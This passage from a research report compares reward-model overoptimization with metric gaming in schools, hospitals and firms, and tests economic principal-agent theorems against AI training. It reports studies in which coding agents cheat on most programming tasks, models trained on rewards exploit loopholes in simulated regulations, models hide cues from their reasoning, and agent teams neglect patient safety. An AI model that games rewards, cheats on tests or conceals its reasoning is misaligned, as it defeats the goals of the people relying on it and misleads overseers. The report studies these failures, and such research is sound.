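Here $R$ is the gain in the gold score, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ vary smoothly with the size of the proxy model. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ in the first formula, the gain peaks at $d = 2$ and returns to zero at $d = 4$. For best-of-$n$, $K = \ln n - (n-1)/n$, so the gain peaks at about 147 answers. At about 24 million answers, the answer the proxy scores highest would be no better than one picked at random.

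*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) later examined methods that train a model on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too, but a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-$n$ formula, fitted about equally well. The results therefore gave little reason to prefer one formula over the other.

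Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain the rising part. They assume that the true quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then for any positive number $t$, a way of choosing answers with divergence $K$ can improve average quality by at most

$$\frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This limit is tightest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The gain therefore grows no faster than the square root of the divergence, which matches the early part of the older curves. The number of human comparisons $M$ used to train the reward model sets a second limit, which grows roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$. Beyond some point, more optimization is useless without more data, and adding data raises this limit very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%.

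Aouad and colleagues tested this with a large gold model and three smaller proxies, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square-root formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gains when the labels were noise-free and around 95% when they were noisy. For the smallest proxy, however, a plain logarithm fit almost as well.

Their theory explains why the gain rises and then levels off, but not why it falls. In the theory, the proxy is the best possible estimate of quality from the available data, so optimising it harder can never reduce expected quality. A real reward model must be wrong in some more systematic way. Heavy tails could produce a fall, but Kwa and colleagues didn't find them in the models they measured. A more likely reason, given in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), is that optimising leads to answers unlike those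 in the reward model's training data, and the reward model then relies on superficial signs of quality, such as length or a confident tone.

In Wang and colleagues' own unifying account, a reward compresses complicated human values into one number and so gives good and bad answers the same score. The optimizer finds the bad ones when they are easier to produce. This is close to what John and colleagues mean by ways of raising the proxy that don't serve the goal. Neither account covers how fast the damage grows.

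The gain doesn't always fall, either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists four patterns that researchers have derived for methods that pick among finished answers: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. For example, if a reward model adds the same constant to every score, it still ranks all answers correctly and selection does no harm.

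Recent experiments also give mixed results on whether the proxy diverges from the goal. *ViCo* (2026) trained a model to reproduce charts as code for 2,000 steps, twice the usual length. The model's reward and its scores from a separate AI judge rose together, and the judge's scores slipped only from 3.6 to 3.5 near the end. But in *SpecBench* (2026), the gap between measured and real performance widened as coding agents took more steps. Three leading models of the time cheated in roughly 70% to 84% of cases on one set of programming tasks and less often on another.

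### Test scores in Kentucky and Chicago

Schools have produced some of the clearest human evidence, because researchers can compare a test that matters to teachers with one that doesn't. In the 1990s, Kentucky rewarded and punished schools according to a new state test. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron compared its results with those of a sample of Kentucky pupils on a national test that had no consequences for schools. The score changes below are in standard deviations.

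| Kentucky pupils | State test | National test |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth-grade mathematics, 1992–96 | +0.61 | +0.17 |
| Eighth-grade mathematics, 1992–96 | +0.52 | +0.13 |
| Fourth-grade reading, 1992–94 | +0.76 | −0.03 |

A 1991 study by Koretz and colleagues suggests how this happens. A large American school district replaced its mathematics test with a similar one from another publisher, and the average third-grade score dropped by half a school year. Within four years, scores had returned to their old level. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of pupils, who scored about half a school year lower than pupils had in the last year that test counted. Teachers had apparently switched from preparing pupils for the old test to preparing them for the new one.

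Brian Jacob studied Chicago pupils who took both a high-stakes and a low-stakes test. After the city attached penalties to its test in 1996, scores on it rose sharply, but younger pupils didn't improve on the state's low-stakes test. Part of the rise came from skills specific to the high-stakes test and from pupils trying harder on it.

Pupils in Kentucky did learn more mathematics, but much less than their state test scores suggested. None of these studies recorded the decline that Gao and colleagues saw after the peak. Perhaps nobody pushed schools hard enough, or something else, such as parents or professional pride, stopped teachers from going further.

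### Hospital waiting times

From the early 2000s, the English health service set strict targets for waiting times, and managers who missed them could lose their jobs. The National Audit Office reported in 2001 that nine hospital trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting about 6,000 patients. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood later described ambulance services that recorded a suspiciously large number of arrivals just inside the eight-minute target.

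But the targets also worked. Steven Kelman and John Friedman studied a rule that emergency departments should deal with nearly all patients within four hours. Waiting times fell dramatically, and they found no sign that hospitals did this by neglecting other work or harming patients. Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland, which didn't adopt the same targets, and found that waits for planned treatment fell in England without measurable damage to other care.

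Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye found a more mixed response to the four-hour rule. Many patients left the emergency department just before the deadline, and doctors admitted more patients to hospital, partly to meet the target. Yet affected patients waited about 20 minutes less, and their death rate fell by about 14%. Anyone who saw only the cluster of departures would probably have called the response gaming and expected patients to suffer.

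The result may differ from schools partly because a short wait is part of what patients want, whereas a high mark is only a sign of learning. John and colleagues expect proxies so directly connected to the goal to resist failure. Burns's explanation also fits, since doctors and nurses presumably wanted patients to wait less too. Both are reasonable, but to test them we would have to classify the next set of targets before seeing how people responded.

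### A shared curve or only a shared direction?

In both Kentucky and the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the proxy improved more than the goal. But the $p/2$ calculation already gives us reason to expect this wherever people select on a noisy measure, whether they are choosing lessons or answers. The Kentucky results should therefore hardly change our forecast for a reward model. English emergency care didn't show even this harmful pattern, since patients' survival improved along with the measure.

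A shared curve would be much more informative, because a school study could then help a developer decide when to stop training. Nobody has found one, and it isn't clear what its horizontal axis would be, since a school has no obvious equivalent of $d$. Even within AI, $d$ doesn't measure pressure consistently across optimization methods. In their forum summary of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues report that reinforcement learning uses much more divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same amount of optimization.

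The harm also seems to have different causes. Teachers are short of time and have careers to protect, a drug acts directly on the brain's measure of value, and a reward model gives inaccurate scores to answers unlike those it was trained on. These causes need different remedies. Training on more human comparisons may improve a reward model, but a longer exam of the same kind won't stop teachers from preparing pupils for it.

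We could compare the share of a proxy's improvement that is real, which is simpler than comparing whole curves. In Kentucky, that share was similar for mathematics in fourth grade (28%) and eighth grade (25%), but it was zero for fourth-grade reading. The mathematics share would have been a bad forecast for reading in the same schools, so there is little reason to trust it for a language model.

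## Do theorems about employers and employees hold for AI systems?

Nobody has found a curve that fits both schools and reward models, but a theorem might apply to both institutions and AI systems even where a measurement doesn't. If a theorem's assumptions hold for a trained model as well as for an employee, its conclusion does too, and if an assumption fails, we can see which results depend on it. The natural theorems to try come from the economics of the principal-agent problem, which is the difficulty of getting a hired party with its own interests and private information to serve whoever hired it.

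### Bonuses and risk

Suppose a shop owner can't watch a salesperson work and sees only the monthly sales, which depend on effort and luck. A fixed salary gives the salesperson no financial reason to try harder. Pay based entirely on sales gives them that reason, but also exposes them to all the risk of a bad month. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) explains this trade-off, and *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) derives the best compromise.

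Let effort $a$ produce sales of $a + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is luck with variance $\sigma^2$. The owner pays a salary plus a share $b$ of sales. If effort costs the salesperson $\tfrac{1}{2}ca^2$, the best choice is $a = b/c$, where a little more effort costs as much as it earns. A risk-averse person also values uncertain pay at less than its average, and here the difference is $\tfrac{1}{2}rb^2\sigma^2$, where $r$ measures risk aversion. The owner and salesperson together gain

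$$\frac{b}{c} - \frac{b^2}{2c} - \frac{1}{2}rb^2\sigma^2$$

which is largest when

$$b^* = \frac{1}{1 + rc\sigma^2}$$

With $r = 2$, $c = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.5$, the salesperson should receive half of any extra sales. With $r = 0$ the share is 1, so the owner in effect rents the shop to the salesperson for a fixed fee, and the salesperson keeps all the proceeds from sales.

We subtract the salesperson's effort and risk because the owner has to pay a salary that makes up for both, or nobody would take the job.

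### Bonuses for the wrong thing

In that model, the owner pays for exactly what the owner wants. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by their distortion as well as their risk. Suppose there are two kinds of effort, $a_1$ and $a_2$. The employer values $f_1a_1 + f_2a_2$ but can pay only for $g_1a_1 + g_2a_2$. If effort costs $\tfrac{1}{2}a_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}a_2^2$ and the employee doesn't mind risk, Gibbons shows that the employee chooses efforts of $bg_1$ and $bg_2$, and that the best bonus rate is

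$$b^* = \frac{f_1g_1 + f_2g_2}{g_1^2 + g_2^2} = \frac{|f|}{|g|}\cos\theta$$

We treat $f$ and $g$ as vectors with lengths $|f|$ and $|g|$ and an angle $\theta$ between them. When the lengths are equal, the best rate is $\cos\theta$, which is 1 if the measure points the same way as the goal, 0.5 if they are 60 degrees apart, and 0 if they are at right angles.

Holmström applies this kind of model to the American bank Wells Fargo, which rewarded branch managers for selling customers additional products. Some managers opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. If the bank values only genuine sales but its measure counts fake accounts equally, then $f = (1,0)$, $g = (1,1)$ and the best rate is 0.5. The fake accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties.

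A bonus can create bad incentives even if the measure it's based on correlates highly with the goal. Gibbons points out that a company's earnings and share price may both rise in a boom, yet a manager paid on earnings could still neglect anything that takes years to produce results.

Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, combine risk and distortion in one formula:

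$$b^* = \frac{|f||g|\cos\theta}{|g|^2 + r\sigma^2}$$

If both lengths are 1 and the angle is 60 degrees, the best rate is 0.25 with the earlier values of $r$ and $\sigma^2$, and 0.5 if the employee doesn't mind risk. The distortion result therefore holds even without risk aversion.

These formulas give the best contract, which may not be the one employers choose. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004) examined bonuses for car dealership managers. Firms seemed to base the main bonus on the best available measure, judged by risk, distortion and how easily managers could manipulate it. *Performance Measure Properties* (2007) found that dealerships used second and third bonuses partly to compensate for the main measure's weaknesses. It also found that riskier measures received less weight, as theory predicts. Earlier research had struggled to detect this pattern even in people,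 so we shouldn't assume it holds for AI systems.

### When the best bonus is none

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) contains the best-known result about several tasks. A homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not how carefully the builder works. The builder enjoys the work up to a point, so will work some hours without a bonus and divide them as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for punctuality leads the builder to focus entirely on finishing on time. If a careless job is worthless, the homeowner does best to pay a fixed wage.

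This holds even if the builder doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom make the same point about teachers, who may stop encouraging curiosity if their pay depends on test scores. An employer can also assign the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, then pay a strong bonus only to the first.

*The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026) shows that a company may do best with a manager who cares more than its investors do about a goal that is harder to measure than profit. The manager's bias offsets the incentive to neglect that goal for a profit bonus, so the company can reward profit more strongly without losing the other goal.

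### What happens when we replace the employee with a model

Risk aversion is the first assumption to fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises a model's average reward without penalising its spread, so $r$ is zero and the first formula gives full-strength incentives however noisy the reward is. A developer might still have good reason for caution with a noisy reward, because choosing the highest-scoring answers partly means choosing lucky ones. This selection effect is unrelated to a worker's dislike of uncertain pay, though both would lead to the same advice.

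The distortion result doesn't require risk aversion, but it does require something equivalent to effort cost. An obvious candidate is the penalty that developers often apply when training moves a model away from its original version. The derivation that follows is original to this report and untested.

Let $K$ again be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and the original distributions of answers. Suppose training maximises $b$ times the average reward, minus $K$. Suppose also that each answer has two qualities, such as accuracy and a confident tone, which vary independently among the original model's answers with a mean of zero and a variance of one, following normal distributions. The reward is $g_1$ times the first quality plus $g_2$ times the second. Training then shifts the average qualities to $bg_1$ and $bg_2$ and leaves their spread unchanged, and the penalty is

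$$K = \tfrac{1}{2}(bg_1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(bg_2)^2$$

These are exactly the efforts and the effort cost in Gibbons's model. The penalty therefore determines how strongly the AI system responds to a reward, just as effort cost does for an employee.

The best $b$ need not be the same. An employer has to compensate the employee for effort, but a developer doesn't have to compensate a model for moving away from its original answers. If the developer cares only about true quality, the gain is $b(f_1g_1 + f_2g_2)$. This grows with $b$ as long as the angle is below 90 degrees, so there is no best strength.

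A best strength exists if departing from the original model destroys something else that the developer values, such as skill at translation. Let $\lambda$ be the loss per unit of $K$. The developer then gains

$$b(f_1g_1 + f_2g_2) - \frac{\lambda b^2}{2}(g_1^2 + g_2^2)$$

which, if $f$ and $g$ have the same length, is largest at

$$b^* = \frac{\cos\theta}{\lambda}$$

At 60 degrees, the best strength is 0.5 if $\lambda = 1$, as it was for the employee, but 5 if $\lambda = 0.1$.

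| In the employment model | Closest counterpart in training | Does it do the same job? |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus rate | Weight on reward relative to the penalty | Yes |
| Effort on each task | Shift in each quality of the answers | Yes, under the assumptions above |
| Cost of effort | Penalty for leaving the original model | It sets the response, but may not be a real loss |
| Risk aversion | None in ordinary training | No |
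| Wage the employee will accept | None | No |

Evidence suggests that the loss is real but that the penalty measures it badly. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that training on human feedback made a model worse at some standard language tests. Even a much larger penalty didn't fully repair the damage, while mixing in some of the model's original training helped considerably. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted much like stopping training early.

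To test the derivation, researchers could take one starting model and several reward models, scaled so that their scores vary equally on the starting model's answers. Under the assumptions above, the cosine equals the correlation between the reward and a more trusted score on those answers. Researchers should calculate this correlation among answers to the same question, because differences in difficulty between questions could raise or lower both scores together, as an economic boom raises both earnings and share prices.

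They would then decide how much each loss on unrelated abilities matters, train at many strengths, and record the trusted score minus the weighted losses. The best strength for a reward model with a correlation of 0.8 should be twice that for one with a correlation of 0.4. This prediction could easily fail. If reward models become inaccurate once answers look unfamiliar, the angle changes during training, and the correlation at the start may be of little use for deciding when to stop.

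### Do several tasks compete in a model?

Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed-wage result also holds without risk aversion. A coding agent with a limited number of steps can use them to pass tests or to make a program easy to maintain, but only passing tests is easy to score. If maintainability is essential, the theorem implies that the best reward for passing tests is zero.

The builder already knows how to build, so a bonus only redirects existing skills. Training with rewards also creates skills, so a developer who removed the reward for passing tests might end up with a model that can't pass them. The theorem is more likely to apply to a final round of training for a model that is already competent.

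The recent result about biased managers suggests an experiment. Developers could take two equally capable models, one of which favours maintainable code because of earlier training, and reward both for passing tests. If the result carries over to AI systems, the best reward for that model should be stronger than the best reward for the other. We wouldn't expect this difference just because we call a model an agent, so finding it would be some evidence that the two domains share more than vocabulary.

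Dropping a measure from the reward may not end its influence, though. Kaarbøe and Olsen note that teachers without bonuses may still teach to the test, because good scores could help their careers. A developer who leaves a test out of training but releases whichever version scores highest on it creates a similar pressure, even though the model has no career.

### Gaps in the contract

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019) is the most influential attempt to bring this economics into alignment research. They apply it because designers can't specify the right reward for every situation, just as employers and employees can't write a contract that covers everything. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room may knock over a vase in its path. A human worker would walk around the vase even if the contract didn't mention it, because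 law and social norms supply unwritten terms.

Comparing the robot with the worker is useful because it shows something that the worker has and the robot lacks. Calling the reward an incomplete contract adds nothing new about the robot. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that can work out the unwritten terms. They also point to technical results in economics, including results on multiple tasks, but whether each result holds for AI depends on its assumptions.

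Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore showed that people invest too little in a joint project if they expect their partner to demand better terms later, and that owning the assets can protect them. This result about incomplete contracts seems not to transfer directly to AI systems, because it depends on a party holding back for fear of a worse deal. A model in ordinary training doesn't do that, although the company that builds it might when dealing with a customer.

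Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, turns to the law of agency, which has governed delegation for centuries. Kolt reasons that economics describes the structure of the problem, while the law offers principles for dealing with it. For example, a human agent can normally appoint a subagent only if the agent reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when the two can't communicate. A developer could adopt the same rule for an AI agent that hands work to other agents.

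That would be a borrowed rule rather than a prediction, and the rule could be good even if people and models have nothing in common psychologically. Kolt also doesn't claim that AI systems are legally agents. Under the standard American summary of agency law, computer programs are at present merely instruments of the people who use them.

Much of Kolt's article is about what doesn't carry over to AI systems. Fines and profit shares work on people who care about money. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who observes that making an AI care about its own resources would create the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to solve. Kolt adds that human agents often fail through disloyalty, while AI agents often fail through incompetence, as when a customer-service agent gives the wrong answer about an unfamiliar policy.

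The objection about money seems right for a model already in use, but it doesn't undermine the formulas, because the reward during training serves the same purpose as the bonus without anyone paying the model. The contrast between disloyalty and incompetence is also less clear than Kolt suggests. The models that Siegel and Turpin describe learned to give the cued answer and to leave the cue out of their reasoning, which is hard to explain as incompetence.

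### Agents who know more than their principals expect

Economists assume that the agent has private information, but they usually also assume that the principal knows what the agent could do. In 2020, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined what the principal-agent literature implies about AI risk, partly in response to the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had argued that the literature gives no reason to expect agents to extract much more from their principals as they become more intelligent. Carlier and Davidson replied that it offers little evidence either way, because its models rarely include a principal who is much less capable than the agent. The models also usually assume that contracts are enforceable, and small changes in assumptions can reverse their conclusions.

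The Wells Fargo example shows why the principal's knowledge matters. With a bonus rate of 0.5, the bank and its manager jointly gain 0.25. Suppose a cleverer manager discovers a third activity that is worthless to the bank but raises the measure three times as much per unit of effort as either of the other two. Then $g = (1,1,3)$ and the best rate falls to $1/11$, or about 0.09. If the bank doesn't know about the activity and keeps the rate at 0.5, the joint gain of 0.25 becomes a loss of 0.875. The theorem is still correct, but the bank can't use it to choose a safe bonus.

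Carlier and Davidson's conclusion means that we can't be reassured about superhuman AI just because ordinary contracts usually keep clever employees in check, though it doesn't show that such AI will exploit its principals.

### Results and names in two papers from 2026

LaCroix justifies applying theorems about employers and employees to AI systems by arguing that AI alignment has the same structure as other kinds of delegation. Misalignment can come from objectives, information or a conflict among principals. Predictive policing involves all three, since software trained on arrest records may send officers back to neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, and residents can't inspect the software or easily change it.

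The three categories help us notice different kinds of failure, but the theorems behind some of the economic terms don't hold for AI systems. LaCroix uses "adverse selection" for the difficulty of seeing how a neural network works. In economics, the term describes what happens when people know more about themselves than the other party does and act on that knowledge. For example, healthy people may drop out of an insurance scheme, leaving it with sicker customers and higher costs. This result depends on people being able to leave, and a network can't turn down a job. The result might instead apply to developers, who know more about their models than customers do and can decide which ones to sell.

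LaCroix points out that AI systems, unlike employees, bring no values of their own, which also limits how far the theorems transfer. In the idealised economic model, conflicting interests cause no trouble if both sides have the same information, because the principal can write a suitable contract. This result doesn't carry over to AI, because LaCroix thinks a badly specified objective is enough to cause misalignment there.

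LaCroix's "scaling hypothesis" comes closer to a prediction. The hypothesis is that alignment becomes harder as systems grow more general, spread into more settings and affect more kinds of people. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, would be an easy case because its goal is narrow. LaCroix presents the hypothesis as a claim about structure rather than a theorem. It would be hard to test, because LaCroix also argues that nobody can measure degrees of misalignment when the objectives are complex enough, which is where it predicts the most trouble.

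*Alignment as Institutional Design* goes further and calls the analogy with political economy exact. It justifies the transfer by comparing training on human feedback, which corrects a model's outputs one at a time, to policing a city that has no property rights. It proposes dividing an AI into five modules, for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation, that compete for computing resources. If one module made up an answer that contradicted stored facts, the others would penalize it, so that fabrication would leave it worse off than honesty.

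The paper takes the number of modules from an earlier design and uses Ronald Coase's account of why firms exist to justify limiting that number. In Coase's account, firms grow until organising one more activity internally costs as much as buying it on the market. The same reasoning could determine how many modules an AI should have, but someone would have to measure the resources used to coordinate within and between them. The paper doesn't do this or offer a theorem or experiment showing that honesty would take fewer resources. It also defines a market so broadly that a child earning sweets with a smile is taking part in one. Almost any arrangement of modules would then be a market, so calling it one doesn't help us predict whether the system will tell the truth.

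The proposal itself could still work. To test it, researchers could build the modules, vary the penalty for contradicting stored facts, and count fabricated answers. They would also have to check that the modules' answers hadn't become bland and noncommittal, which the paper describes as a possible stable outcome.

### A result that needs no theory of the model's mind

Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit's *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) separates direct alignment, which is whether an AI system serves its operator's goals, from social alignment, which takes account of its effects on everyone else. Korinek and Balwit use economics because social alignment involves externalities, the costs or benefits of a decision to people who had no part in it, and economists have studied these for a century.

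Suppose a delivery company earns $10x - x^2/2$ from $x$ units of deliveries, and each unit causes noise that costs the neighbours 4. An AI dispatcher that serves the company perfectly will choose 10 units, although 6 would maximise the joint gain of the company and its neighbours. A less reliable dispatcher that managed only 7 units would produce a joint gain of 17.5, compared with 10 under the perfect one. Better direct alignment can therefore make social alignment worse. Charging the company 4 per unit would make 6 its most profitable choice, so the perfect dispatcher would choose 6.

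This result carries over to AI systems more securely than the others because the company responds to the charge whether the dispatcher is a person or a program. All we assume about the AI is that it does what the company wants, so the result can't help with direct alignment. If the dispatcher pursued something other than the company's profit, a charge on the company might not reduce the noise at all.

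## Do findings about human institutions predict what AI systems do?

A theorem carries over to AI systems if its assumptions hold for them. But much of what we know about institutions is empirical. For example, companies look for gaps in regulations, and people in a crowd wait for someone else to act. Researchers have to observe AI systems to learn whether they do the same, and several groups did so in 2026.

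When an AI system behaves like a company or a crowd, the similarity is weak evidence for a common theory if the researchers thought of the comparison afterwards, or if the model could have learned the behaviour from descriptions in its training data. The evidence is stronger if the researchers wrote down a prediction before testing the system, and stronger still if a remedy that works on people also works on the AI.

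### Loopholes in real laws

Legislators often amend a law after someone finds a way to obey its wording while defeating its purpose. If companies exploit laws for the same reason that models exploit rewards, the record of those amendments should help us predict which loopholes a model will find. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this with SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems.

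For 32 of the systems, the researchers took a real regulation, removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes, and added a guide that gave points for outcomes. A language model read the rules and the guide and wrote a plan. A second model predicted the plan's outcomes and scored it, and training adjusted the first model to write higher-scoring plans. Nobody told the first model to look for loopholes. When a plan exploited one, the software added a rule against it, so the model had to find something else.

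Another 20 systems were made-up regulations with planted loopholes. The last 20 moved those regulations to invented worlds, changing the names but keeping the structure. The table shows the share of known fixes that matched at least one of the model's plans. The trained and untrained models had the same number of attempts.

| Rule systems | Untrained model | Model trained on reward |
|---|---|---|
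| Real regulations | 53.75% | 61.25% |
| Made-up regulations | 44.15% | 51.95% |
| Made-up regulations in invented worlds | 60.60% | 52.10% |

Liu and colleagues started from the hypothesis that training would lead models to exploit such gaps, but they did not predict how many.

Most of the success with real regulations didn't depend on the training, which added 7.5 points. The regulations and their amendments are public, so the model had probably read about many of them, and training may have taught it to bring up what it remembered. Memory is a poor explanation for the similar gain on made-up regulations. But if training had taught the model to find gaps in rules generally, changing the names shouldn't have turned a gain of 7.8 points into a loss of 8.5. With only 20 systems in each group, some of this may be chance.

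Liu and colleagues justify the comparison by saying that regulations resemble reward functions, because both set measurable thresholds and leave part of their purpose unstated. However, they turned each regulation into a list of points before giving it to the model. This built the resemblance into the experiment, so the results couldn't have disproved it. A real company also has to deal with judges who consider what a law is for, employees who object and customers who leave. Liu and colleagues call the simulations a controlled proxy and don't use them to estimate real economic damage.

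Multiplying the penalties by 20 made the model take longer to find its first loophole but hardly changed how many it eventually found. Heavier penalties, an obvious remedy from human law, might not deter companies either, since companies can often avoid them with a plan that stays within the wording of a rule.

In the most striking result, the trained model found gaps in an American law on drug patents in the order that institutions had addressed them. It first found one that Congress had closed in 2003, then one that the Supreme Court had restricted in 2013, and later some that Congress was still debating in 2026. This doesn't show that models generally find loopholes in that order, because Liu and colleagues report the sequence for only one law, and three steps will fall in the right order by luck one time in six. The model may also have read histories of the law that describe the reforms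 in order. Researchers could compare the two orders across all 32 regulations, then add laws that legislators amended after the model's training data ended.

The best evidence that the model learned something general comes from a transfer test. A model trained only on real regulations found more of the loopholes planted in invented worlds than a model trained on those worlds. At its best, it was more than 15 points ahead and found at least 67% of the loopholes, compared with 60.6% for the untrained model. It can't have remembered these loopholes, because the researchers had just invented the worlds. But the result is for the best of several versions saved during training, so it probably overstates how well the method works. The transfer is also from one simulation to another. To connect it with human institutions, we would need to know whether the loopholes that companies found first are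 also the ones that models find most easily.

### People who wait for someone else

In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané put students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom and played a recording in which another participant seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% reported the seizure before the recording ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were. Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility.

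Newspaper reports in 1964 that 38 people watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York and did nothing inspired their work, but in 2007 Rachel Manning and colleagues found no evidence for this story. Peter Fischer and colleagues combined decades of experiments in 2011 and confirmed the bystander effect overall, though it was weaker in dangerous emergencies. In 2020 Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and somebody was more likely to help when more people were present.

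These findings are easier to reconcile than they look. The 31% is the chance that one particular listener helps. If five listeners each have that chance and decide independently, the chance that at least one of them helps is

$$1 - 0.69^5 = 0.84$$

which is almost the same as the 85% for a lone listener. Each person can feel less responsible without the victim being less likely to get help, although the help may come later. So the bystander research doesn't by itself predict that a team will do worse than one person.

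Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that teams of AI agents often do. They asked either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight programmers to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the finished program showed which goal its makers had put first.

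With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of cases that the teams' programs caught was 59 percentage points lower than the lone agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a program that recommends popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer couldn't have predicted a model's gap on one task from its gap on the other.

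To look for diffusion of responsibility, the researchers had another language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. The teams did these things less often, and the differences accounted statistically for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. On the news task, these differences consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one of the five models. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. It had to quote evidence for each judgement, but it may still have searched more thoroughly for lapses in the runs that went badly.

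Psychologists already had a remedy, which was to make one person responsible. In 1975 Thomas Moriarty staged thefts of a radio on a crowded beach. When the owner had asked a neighbour to watch it, 95% of neighbours intervened, compared with 20% otherwise. Srinivasan and colleagues similarly made one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program and let it change any file. On the sepsis task this worked well for three of the five models, and adding a written safety specification made it more reliable. Neither telling all eight programmers that they were personally responsible nor having agents review each other's work closed the gap.

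A psychologist would have expected roughly this result, but the psychology came after the findings. An earlier study had already found the gap between teams and lone agents, and Srinivasan and colleagues write that the safety lead's success suggested diffusion of responsibility as the explanation.

The gap might instead come from dividing up the work. Developers train models to follow instructions closely, and each programmer on a team had instructions to build one part. Only an agent working alone had the whole program as its job. Sharing responsibility failed even though those programmers had permission to fix anything, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But Darley and Latané's result was about the number of people, and the programming experiments compared only one agent with nine. Researchers could give one, two or five agents the same whole task and permissions, then see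 whether each agent becomes less likely to run the test as the team grows.

### Agents that share a budget or a road

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) varied the size of groups in which each agent worked for a different person. In one task, the agents shared a limited computing budget. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol.

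That resembles the bystander curve, but the totals are less consistent. The average number of active agents fell from 2.6 to 1.6 for Sonnet 5 and rose from 3.3 to 4 for GPT-5.6-sol. The larger teams also faced different scenarios. Unlike the students on the intercom, each agent had its own user's jobs to run, so it had less reason to leave the work to someone else.

The teams did worse overall than a single agent serving everyone, but the remedies depended on the task, so a manager who knew only that groups do worse than individuals wouldn't have known which to try. On the computing budget, adding a team leader helped at every team size. On shared food orders and bookings, letting only a leader complete the purchase did little. When the researchers reran failed Claude Opus 5 runs with this rule, the agents satisfied the user's special request 47% of the time, compared with 46% when the task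 was rerun unchanged. The problem was that agents completed the purchase before reading their messages, and blocking purchases until they had read them raised the figure to 73%. In a clinic with a full calendar, stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% that a single coordinator achieved.

Paliskara and colleagues looked for explanations after seeing their results and didn't set out to test a theory about people, but we can still compare those results with a well-known finding about humans. In laboratory games about shared resources, people usually cooperate better when they can talk. For Opus 5, a messaging channel raised the score on the computing budget from 7% to 30% of the best possible, but it lowered success in the clinic from 81.0% to 69.5%. A prediction based on the human finding would have been right about the budget but wrong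 about the clinic, where agents without the channel could still read shared patient notes.

AI groups can also fail because their members are copies of the same model, an explanation that psychologists studying a crowd of strangers rarely have to consider. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents choosing between two resources, where a group could finish all eight jobs only if it used both. None of the 24 groups finished every job when all nine members saw the same number in their instructions, but nine groups did when the same numbers were spread so that each member saw a different one.

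*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) compares people and AI directly in a traffic experiment. Fifty AI agents chose repeatedly between two identical roads that became slower as more drivers used them. When a daily tip named the road that had been emptier the day before, the agents divided fairly evenly and averaged 64 minutes. When the researchers added a warning that many others might follow the tip, about 96% of the agents crowded onto one road and averaged 95 minutes, although any one of them could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone.

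Groups of 20 people who got the same tip and warning stayed close to an even split, while groups of 20 agents averaged 95 minutes. Group size therefore doesn't explain the difference. A forecast based on the human data would have been wrong for this model. Results from two other model families shifted in the same direction, but their agents didn't get stuck on one road.

### Cheating that spreads

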